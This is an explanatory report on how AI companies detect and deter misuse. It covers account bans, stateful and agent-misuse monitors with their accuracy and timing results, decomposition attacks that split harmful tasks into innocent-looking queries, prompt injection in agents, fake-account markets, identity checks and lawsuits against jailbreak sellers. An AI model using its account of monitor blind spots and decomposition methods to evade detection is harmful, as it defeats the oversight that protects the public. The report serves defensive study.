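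Data theft is much faster. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft within hours at one software company. At another victim, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who opens the case the next morning is too late to stop a theft that fast but can help prevent the next one.

Anthropic's study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. About two-thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Most of the misuse was therefore preparation, which gives a company some chance to act before the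 attack. But people who have finished writing their malware can use it without Claude.

The typical account had used Claude for 16 different techniques. Activity that extensive leaves a lot of evidence, which supports the case for detection, but it also means these users got a lot of help before losing access. The number is probably lower for banned accounts in general, since Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyse.

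They also found that the number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to how dangerous it was. They gave each account a risk score out of 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much Claude could contribute, and the actual or possible damage. The score correlated at only 0.27 with the number of techniques. The one group to score 100, which ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, had used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had set Claude up to carry out most stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. A detector that only counts suspicious requests could rank such a group below an amateur who makes more of them.

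Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the behaviour of the highest-risk users. This benefit of detection lasts even if the banned user comes back, because the classifiers are now better at catching the next person who tries the same thing.

Some banned users come back. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fake accounts that people at the Chinese company Alibaba were using to copy Claude's abilities into their own models, those people quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. A supporter of Bangladesh's Awami League party was already rotating through 29 accounts to produce fake news, and Anthropic expects further attempts. These cases show that a ban may only interrupt a well-organised group. The share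 of banned users who return is unknown, since Anthropic knows only about the ones it catches again.

### Why ban counts say little about deterrence

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It reported 1.1 million for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026). For the first half of 2026, it reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

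These totals count would-be bombmakers together with people who broke a minor rule. A person can lose an account for using Claude in a country where Anthropic does not offer it, which is the official reason the two toxin researchers lost theirs. Part of the increase could also come from counting bans under more rules. The two 2025 updates mention only violations of the usage policy, while those from 2026 add the terms of service and the rules on supported countries.

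The number of banned accounts can also overstate how many people were stopped, because one operation can use many accounts. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot reached Claude through a network of 5,380 fake accounts. Banning a network like that adds thousands to the total but stops only one operation, and the total rises again if the operators open thousands more accounts and those are banned too. Appeals show that some bans are mistakes, and these count until they are reversed, or even afterward if Anthropic doesn't subtract them.

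To estimate the harm prevented, we would need to know what the banned users would have done next and whether they did it anyway with another tool. Deterrence is even harder to measure from ban counts, because people who are deterred never create an account to ban. Successful deterrence would therefore lower the count, while banned users who return and are banned again would raise it. An eightfold rise in bans could reflect better detection, more misuse, more users or some mixture of the three.

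Banning accounts costs Anthropic revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke the company's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's S-1, a document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. It therefore has a financial reason to hesitate before banning a customer who pays well when the evidence is unclear.

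### Harm spread over harmless-looking requests

Misuse is hardest to detect when none of the requests looks harmful. In January 2025, someone set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, and one person died. The bomber had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked outright how to build a bomb. An OpenAI threat report from the same year describes people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and got help with cover letters and interview questions, much as an honest applicant might.

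Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, use both cases to argue that companies have to look for misuse across a user's whole history. They tested how much an attacker could gain from a decomposition attack, which splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. The attacker in their test has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with safeguards. The weak model writes the questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model puts the answers together.

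Most existing safety tests were too easy to show whether this helps, because a weak model could pass them on its own. Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity to make them more dangerous. They kept the 4,042 of 4,800 questions for which several strong models agreed on the answer. A model with safety training refused 1,227 of those. They then removed the ones that weak models could usually answer, which left 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions.

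GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, mainly because it refused. The best conventional jailbreak tested raised this to 18.7%, and splitting up the questions raised it to 50.6%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, a conventional jailbreak did slightly better than splitting (67.3% against 65.6%). Splitting had its clearest advantage on the model that was best at refusing, so hardening may push skilled attackers towards this method. However, answering multiple-choice questions correctly is still far from building a working weapon.

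Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the attacks. They measured each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | What it judges | AUC on jailbreaks | AUC on split-up tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | One request | 0.71 | 0.60 |
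| Llama Guard 3, trained on examples of the attacks | One request | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| The same trained detector | A user's most suspicious requests | Not given | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger model | A user's most suspicious requests | Not given | 0.86 |

The last two rows use what Brown and colleagues call a stateful defence. It scores every request a user makes, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and passes them together to a model that classifies whether the user looks harmful. This takes only one extra call to the model. It works better than reading the user's latest requests, because harmless ones can't push an old suspicious one off the list. With the larger model, classifying users instead of single requests raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86.

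But all the detectors produced many more false positives when attackers mixed in a lot of harmless requests. The harmless users in the test were also asking about hazardous biology and hacking. Most chatbot users don't, so they should be easier to clear. The detectors were also fairly weak models even when the test came out, and a company can use much better ones now. Neither point helps much with real biologists and security researchers, whose requests look most like a misuser's.

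### Catching misuse in time

A monitor may recognise misuse too late to prevent it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested timing as well as accuracy. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Others contain a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email.

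For each harmful transcript, they marked a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls within the window.

They tested 17 monitor set-ups and allowed each to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. Four of them, all using Google's Gemma 4 model, did as follows on split-up tasks:

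| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged at any time | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judged by what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judged by the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant quotations that a first model picks out for a second to judge | 93% | 50% |

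Each percentage is the monitor's best result within the 10% limit, so the two percentages in the same row can come from different settings. Reading the whole conversation clearly helped the monitors detect misuse, but even the best one flagged it at the right time in only half the cases.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no harm by itself. Early flags are a serious problem in a system that automatically stops an agent, because it would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. They matter less when a flag only leads a person to review the account, and they may even help the investigation by starting it sooner.

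The same goes for another result that Pramod and colleagues count against the monitors. They altered copies of the harmful transcripts so that the agent refuses as soon as the user asks for something harmful. Most of the monitoring models they tried still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies when judging the agent's actions. Since the agent did nothing wrong, these flags count as false positives in the benchmark. But a company deciding whether to keep a customer has good reason to care about harmful requests even when the model refuses them, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case.

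Prompt injections raise a different problem for bans, because the account holder is usually the victim. The monitor that assessed the combined effect of the tasks was barely better than chance at detecting injections, with an AUC of 0.52, while the one that assessed the agent's actions reached 0.985. The better monitor can detect that the agent is doing harm but not who intended it, so somebody has to trace the instruction to its origin before banning anyone.

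These figures probably overstate how well the monitors would detect real misuse. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and the attackers in the transcripts did not adapt to the monitors. A 10% false-positive rate would also be far too high for a public chatbot.

### Looking for 1,000 people among 100 million

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are serious misusers, and a detector catches 90% of the misusers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Even this accurate a detector would flag about 100,000 innocent users along with 900 misusers. If the company automatically banned everyone flagged, it would ban about 111 innocent people for every misuser.

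As with blocked requests, most flags are wrong because misuse is so rare. Before a flag, the odds that a user is a misuser are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by 900 (the detection rate of 0.9 divided by the false-positive rate of 0.001), which raises them to about 1 to 111. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag only one innocent user in a million.

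Human review makes false flags more manageable. If checking a flag takes ten minutes, 100,000 flags take about 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for ten people, which a large company can afford. At the 10% false-positive rate in the October benchmark, there would be 10 million false flags, and the company would need about a thousand reviewers to check them in a year.

If reviewers confirm 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, the company is left with 810 misusers and about 1,000 innocent people. A second, independent check with the same error rates would leave 729 misusers and about 10 innocent people. The checks would have to use different evidence, such as payment records or links to known criminals, because two reviewers reading the same ambiguous conversation are likely to make the same mistake.

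The formula for repeated attempts also applies to innocent users. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. Someone who makes 1,000 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, so among 100 million such users, about 9.5 million would get one. If a company waits for a second flag before it opens a review, only about 0.5% of these users would face review. But the chance of reviewing a misuser who makes 100 attempts, with q at 2%, would drop from 87% to 60%.

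That is a good trade if the false flags are independent, but for some people they won't be. A novelist writing about a poisoner or a security researcher testing a client's network may set off the same detector every week. More flags from that detector add little evidence of misuse, and a reviewer has to find out what they are doing and why.

Waiting for a second flag also relies on the misuser making every attempt from one account. If an operator spread those 100 attempts over 29 accounts, the number the Bangladeshi fake-news operation used, the chance of two flags on any one of them would be only about 5%, unless the company could link the accounts.

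## The case for knowing who the user is

A ban penalizes a misuser only to the extent that regaining access is difficult. If it takes only a new email address and a few minutes, F is close to zero for anyone willing to open another account.

Cheap accounts also undo much of what hardening and detection achieve together. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working and a 2% chance of being detected, an attacker has about a one-in-20 chance of success before the first ban, as calculated earlier. An attacker who opens a new account after every ban, and whom the company never recognises, has a 38% chance of success by the tenth account and a 91% chance by the fiftieth. On average, this attacker loses about 20 accounts before a jailbreak works.

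Identity verification makes those 20 accounts more expensive. It also lets the company sanction the person instead of the account, because the company can recognise someone it has already banned and can give the police a name. A company that knows who its users are can also give some of them, such as biologists and security researchers, help that it refuses to everyone else, so hardening hinders them less.

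### What a fake account costs

Many online platforms make new users confirm a phone number with a texted code. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) studied the market that sells these confirmations to people who want fake accounts, and built a daily price index covering more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The last column applies them to the 20 accounts in the example.

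| Country | Average price of one phone verification | Price of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $1.60 |
| UK | $0.10 | $2.00 |
| US | $0.26 | $5.20 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $64.80 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $98.60 |

These are averages across social networks, shops, games and other services, so the price for a chatbot account may differ. Some of what the suppliers sell also doesn't work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the gap came from the type of phone number, since many platforms now block virtual ones. But even at a 21% success rate, a buyer paying the average US price without refunds would spend only about $1.24 per working account.

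Phone checks are weak because they show that somebody controls a number but don't identify that person. They are also cheap to defeat, because a supplier can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms and spread its cost over all of them. Verifications cost more in Japan and Australia, which the researchers attribute to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID, but even there each one costs less than $5.

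Regulation in one country may mostly push buyers towards phone numbers from another. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, suppliers had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

### Fake accounts in bulk

The biggest networks of fake accounts that Anthropic has described were mainly for distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such developers often use proxy services that resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other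 customers' requests to make them harder to detect.

Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, the letter alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. It also described smaller networks, including more than 1,500 accounts it linked to Xiaomi and 273 it linked to Zhipu.

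At the average US price, 25,000 phone verifications would cost about $6,500, a trivial sum for a company like Alibaba. If every account needed a different person's identity document, the operators would have to find 25,000 people or obtain 25,000 convincing fakes. Identity checks therefore hinder misuse most when it requires many accounts. Someone who wants help with a single weapon may need only a few accounts, and would probably be deterred more by having to attach a real name to them.

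The same network of accounts can serve both distillation and jailbreak misuse. Some of the accounts that Anthropic traced to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the people who run these networks apparently serve any paying customer.

Fraudsters most often exploited the sign-up routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. Offering better terms to students or researchers gives fraudsters a reason to pose as them, and the same risk applies to any scheme that offers vetted users more dangerous capabilities.

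### Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was introducing identity checks for Claude by 13 April 2026, according to a copy of its help page from that date in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The company Persona carries out the checks, and most users can sign up without one. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a person may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and legal reasons.

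The user has to show an original government photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep its own copies or train models on them. The June version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* put the time at under five minutes. That is a small burden for most people, but not for those who lack an accepted document or object to handing one over.

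Anthropic can also require an account holder to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. This separates honest users from fraudsters with fairly little inconvenience. An honest person wrongly suspected loses a few minutes, while someone running 5,000 fake accounts has up to 5,000 checks to pass. But if Anthropic bans a person who has never verified, it has no document on file to compare with the next account, so the check can't link that account to the ban.

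In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to be verified before using its advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under the rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify several.

That limit probably matters as much as the document itself. Phone checks are cheap to defeat because one SIM card can be used many times, whereas one passport should yield only one verified OpenAI account. The same passport could still be used once at every other AI company, so a ban at one company carries over to the others only if they share information.

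OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep the access they already had. Verification therefore protects the more powerful models and special programmes, but does little about misuse of the models anyone can use.

### Getting past a document check

Much less is known about the price of defeating a document check, because the Cambridge index covers only phone verification. The price should be well above $5, since a supplier can't reuse a passport as freely as a SIM card, but it could be $20 or $2,000. In the earlier example, 20 replacement accounts would cost $400 at the lower price and $40,000 at the higher one, so a novice with $30,000 could afford them only at the lower price.

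A misuser can also avoid the check by stealing access from someone who has passed it. In one case in Anthropic's September report, hackers linked to the ShinyHunters group stole AI access keys from a company's software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity verification does not prevent this kind of theft, and may encourage it by making verified accounts more valuable.

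Companies therefore have to protect verified accounts as well as check who opens them. Members of Anthropic's programme for security professionals must replace access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key would stop working within a week. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI requires individuals who use its most permissive cybersecurity models to turn on extra account protection.

Identity renting is harder to prevent. The person who lends their name is the one who gets banned, but someone who has no use for Claude loses nothing from a ban and could lend their identity for very little money. The price should rise if lenders also risk prosecution. A state-backed group can get past identity checks even more easily, because its government can issue genuine documents in any name.

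Verification also fails when the account holder passes on requests from other people. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. Even a perfect check of the account holder's passport would have revealed nothing about this customer, who didn't know that Claude was involved.

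### A separate service for biology

Most current checks apply to an ordinary chatbot or a more capable version of it. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research proposed something more drastic in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written in the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Redwood assumed that jailbreaks would keep working and asked how a company could still prevent a biological attack.

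Its proposal was to train two models. The company would remove subjects such as virology from the main model's training data, so that even someone who jailbroke it would learn little about them. It would train a second model on that material and offer it as a separate service. Customers of that service would have to submit identification such as a passport and pay perhaps five times the normal price. The higher price would discourage unnecessary use and help pay for monitoring.

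A varied set of AI monitors would check the exchanges, and human experts would read the most suspicious, perhaps 1%. If the experts found evidence of bioterrorism, the company would ban the customer permanently, report them to the FBI and consider suing for breach of contract. An attempted jailbreak would also bring a permanent ban and possibly a lawsuit. These penalties would be harsh for users of an ordinary chatbot, where many people try to get around refusals for fun, but they are easier to defend on an expensive specialist service whose customers know the rules.

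Redwood's argument rests on how many questions an attacker has to ask. Suppose a biological attack requires 100 harmful queries and the monitors catch each with a probability of only 5%. The chance of catching the attacker before the last query is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

This is the same formula for repeated attempts used in the case for detection, but identity checks make each detection far more useful. Without them, an attacker who made 100 queries would be detected about five times on average and could replace five accounts for $1.30 at the US phone price. If the identity check is reliable, the first detection ends the attacker's access and gives the FBI the attacker's name.

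Separating biology into its own service also makes misusers easier to find. In the earlier example, with 1,000 misusers among 100 million users, the detector flagged 111 innocent people for every misuser. If a biology service had 100,000 customers, 100 of them misusers, the same detector would flag about one innocent customer for every misuser. The real improvement would be smaller, because professional biologists would set off the detector more often than ordinary users do.

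The 99.4% figure assumes that the attacker needs many queries. If ten were enough, the chance of detection would be only 40%. Redwood doubts that a few good answers would help a bioterrorist much, but accepts that its conclusion could depend on this. The figure also assumes that the monitors' mistakes are independent. An attacker who found a jailbreak that fooled the model and all the monitors could ask 100 questions with no more risk of detection than asking one. Redwood would test for this by having biologists and AI experts attack the system. The system would pass if making about 50 varied bioterrorism queries almost certainly got them caught.

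Another objection is that with enough attackers, one will escape detection. If 200 people tried, each with a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Redwood's reply is that the company should close the service or greatly strengthen it once the FBI has more than three open investigations. That works well if attackers come one after another, because the chance that anyone has escaped detection by the time the fourth is caught is only about 2%. It would help much less if many attackers tried at the same time.

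Redwood did not think this design would suit cybercrime, because a company probably can't remove hacking ability from its main model. It also thought that checking the identity of every customer of that model might be impractical. A company could start without identity checks, estimate the damage its model was causing, and introduce the checks if the damage passed some threshold. A single cyber query matters less than a biological one. On Redwood's rough numbers, a company might only need to keep harmful queries below 100,000 to keep damage below $100 million.

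### Matching credentials to answers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a finer division, in which the user's credentials determine which answers a single model will give. The dilemma is that the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who wants it and why. A model can usually judge this only from what the user writes, and someone planning misuse can easily invent a good reason.

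In Wybitul's design, the model begins to answer and a classifier checks whether the answer falls into a risk category such as advanced virology. If it does, the system looks up the user's verified credentials and either lets the model continue or stops it. Everyday answers need no credentials, and the model refuses clearly harmful requests no matter who makes them.

Wybitul suggests starting with a single high-risk category covering advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. A user would need a work email address from a recognised organisation, and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it, to get answers in this category. In borderline cases the model would keep responding, and the company would log the exchange for review.

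The classifier's task is easier than usual because it only has to identify the subject of a question, not the user's intent. This helps against attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. It looks like coursework, but it could also be one step towards a virus that evades immunity. A person without credentials would get no answer, whatever else they asked. This would also block curious students, and moving the boundary to allow their questions would allow the attacker's too.

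Wybitul suggests basing the classifier on small modules inside the model that hold specialist knowledge, so that the system can detect when the model uses one. This approach is still unproven in large models. A separate classifier, of the kind companies already use, would be simpler.

The larger difficulty is that knowing where people work reveals little about what they intend. The toxin researchers that Anthropic banned worked in state-supported programmes, and could probably have provided a genuine work email and a director to vouch for them. Anthropic would have to judge the institution as well as the person, which is slower and more political than checking a passport.

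### Trusted access and Mythos 5

In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave vetted users capabilities that they withheld from the public. Anthropic restricted its strongest cybersecurity model because, as it admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to release such a model widely. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) illustrates the danger, reporting that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

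Anthropic therefore limited Mythos 5 to trusted partners when it released Fable 5 to the public in June, and has kept this split in later versions. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, the public version can now search for software flaws, but weaker models handle requests for exploits or penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission). Professionals who need more can apply for access to Mythos.

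Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
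| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

Anthropic demands more evidence for more dangerous kinds of access. An individual applying for Defense Access goes through the identity check and describes their security work. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but has no recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two testers with professional certificates and proof of recent work, such as a client reference. An impostor would have to prepare at least a year ahead, which is much harder than passing any phone check. The lowest tier has the weakest vetting and is open to the most people.

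Anthropic continues to monitor users after approving them. It normally requires them to let it retain their data, and it can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Firms that want to use the programme on behalf of customers need separate approval, which reduces the risk of a vetted account serving unvetted people.

By June, OpenAI had a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Most people got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, verified defenders got a version that interfered less with their work, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could contribute to security generally. It forbids users to resell or share access, and a customer can't get GPT-5.5-Cyber just by paying.

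AI access for biology has moved closer to Redwood's plan. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a separate research model that eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use since September. But the separation is not secure. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* explains that vetted organisations can also use the company's mainline models for biological work, so those models still contain much of the relevant knowledge. An unvetted user who jailbreaks one could reach that knowledge without proving their identity, whereas in Redwood's design the main model would contain little of it.

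Vetting also takes time, and many defenders will never go through it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another way to reach them, through security products that run Mythos 5 in the background. A customer might receive a list of suggested patches but could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, and safety depends less on whether the company has identified the customer correctly.

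## The case for legal consequences

A company that knows who a user is can sue them or report them to the police, as well as close their account. To a serious criminal, legal action is a much bigger threat than losing an account that may cost about a dollar to replace. Under a US copyright statute that Microsoft has used against people who sold jailbroken AI access, damages for 2,500 violations start at $500,000. For someone who could pay that, even a one-in-1,000 chance of it is an average loss of $500. Prison takes away years of a person's life and prevents them from carrying on with a second account.

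Legal action is also public. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), most of the company's enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user. Other people who misuse models can read about a lawsuit, whereas they may never hear about those bans.

Courts can also do things an AI company can't, such as ordering the seizure of a website or making third parties reveal who runs it. These orders can shut down a business that supplies many misusers, whereas bans remove its customers one account at a time.

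### Is jailbreaking illegal?

Jailbreaking usually breaks a contract. Under its usage policies, OpenAI may prohibit attempts to circumvent its safeguards, and Microsoft's customer agreement forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in its products. According to PiunikaWeb, the social network X adopted terms, effective 15 January 2026, that mention jailbreaking by name. Under terms like these, jailbreaking is a breach even if the answer harms nobody.

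The usual remedy, though, is to close the account, which the company can do without going to court. To win damages, it would normally have to prove a loss, and it loses almost nothing when its chatbot writes one gory scene. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Microsoft accused the sellers of using its customers' accounts, so it sued them for interfering with those customers' contracts rather than for breaking contracts of their own.

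The main US computer-misuse statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the ban on exceeding access narrowly. A police officer had broken his department's rules by searching a licence-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database.

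Someone who logs into their own chatbot account and gets a forbidden answer is in much the same position as that officer, because they have not entered any file or system that was closed to them. Using a stolen account violates the CFAA, but jailbreaking alone probably does not, though a prosecutor could argue that a classifier is a barrier and the jailbreaker got past it.

Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) fits this reading, since its CFAA claim relies on stolen access keys. Three of the defendants did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft also had to allege a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which one person's jailbreak would rarely cause.

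Microsoft's most ambitious argument relies on copyright law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids supplying tools for doing so. Microsoft argues that its content filters are copyrighted software and that, by getting around them, the defendants reached parts of its system that would otherwise have been closed. If a court accepted this, jailbreaking alone could be illegal, at least when it defeats a separate filter.

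The weak point is that a jailbreaker wants to get the model's answer, not to copy the filter. US appeals courts have disagreed about whether that matters. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a dispute over garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required some connection between the bypass and copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned software that played World of Warcraft automatically.

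Microsoft has good reason to try the argument anyway. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 per act without proof of loss. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts of circumvention and at least 2,500 acts of supplying the tools, so each claim could bring between $500,000 and $6.25 million.

Someone who uses a model to commit fraud or break into a company's network is guilty of fraud or hacking whether or not they had to jailbreak it. A person who jailbreaks a model and gets instructions for a weapon does not yet have a weapon, but the transcript can still matter, because the US law on biological weapons covers attempts, with sentences of up to life, and repeated efforts to get past a refusal are evidence of intent. With child abuse images, the output itself can be illegal, so a successful jailbreak may complete the crime.

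Legislators could also make it an offence to bypass an AI safeguard, but two prominent US laws of 2025 do not. The Take It Down Act, signed in May, punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, regardless of how the images were made. California's SB 53, signed in September, puts its duties on the developers of the most capable models.

A law against bypassing a model's safeguards would let prosecutors act before anyone got hurt, without having to find a stolen key or argue about copyright. But about a quarter of the chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey had tried to get around a refusal, and a law that covered every attempt would criminalize all of them, along with researchers who test safeguards in good faith. A narrower law would require proof that the person meant to cause harm. For the most serious crimes, the law on attempts already covers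 many such people.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' access keys to make prohibited images. The keys were for its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft alleges that members of a group it calls Storm-2139 stole keys, built software to get past the safeguards and sold access to other people, who made thousands of harmful images. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

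Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the case to 19 December 2024. The judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) said the company had also identified two members in Illinois and Florida, but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The company was preparing to refer members to police in the US and abroad.

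The seizure and the lawsuit probably caused more trouble inside the group than a ban would have. Members speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were and what might happen to them. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others posted the lawyers' personal details. People who expect their partners to inform on them will find it harder to run a business together.

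Microsoft describes this as a powerful deterrent. The reaction is good evidence that members were worried, but not that they gave up. Microsoft alleges that the fraud went on until at least January 2025. The lawsuit did not cut off the stolen keys either, because Microsoft had replaced them about three months before it sued.

The group's customers faced less legal risk. One email to the lawyers mentioned a service with more than 3,500 users, and Microsoft sued seven end users without naming them. If the email was right and all seven used that service, about 0.2% of its users were sued.

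Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's actions against hackers and fraudsters, credits the Storm-2139 case with seizing the group's domains and cutting off its revenue. It reports arrests or prison sentences in some cases that did not involve jailbreaks:

| Operation | What it sold | What Microsoft seized | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | AI access through stolen keys | The group's domains, after suing in December 2024 | Microsoft named four defendants |
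| Fake ONNX | Kits for stealing passwords | 240 domains, November 2024 | An Egyptian court imposed prison terms of two to three years in February 2026 |
| RaccoonO365 | Kits for stealing passwords | 338 domains, September 2025 | Police made arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 |
| Storm-1152 | Fake Microsoft accounts | The group's infrastructure, 2023 | Fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% |

The Egyptian sentences came 15 months after the seizure, so a US civil case can be followed by prison abroad, though not quickly. The Storm-1152 result may be more relevant to AI companies. That group had created about 750 million fake accounts, and taking away its infrastructure hindered customers whom nobody had identified. Although it required a court, this is deterrence by denial more than by punishment.

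### Chat logs as evidence

A chatbot account can contain a detailed record of what someone was planning. In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court convicted a 25-year-old man of creating malware with the help of several AI services. He had hidden his purpose from the services, and he received a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years. Creating malware is a crime in Japan, so prosecutors did not have to wait for an attack.

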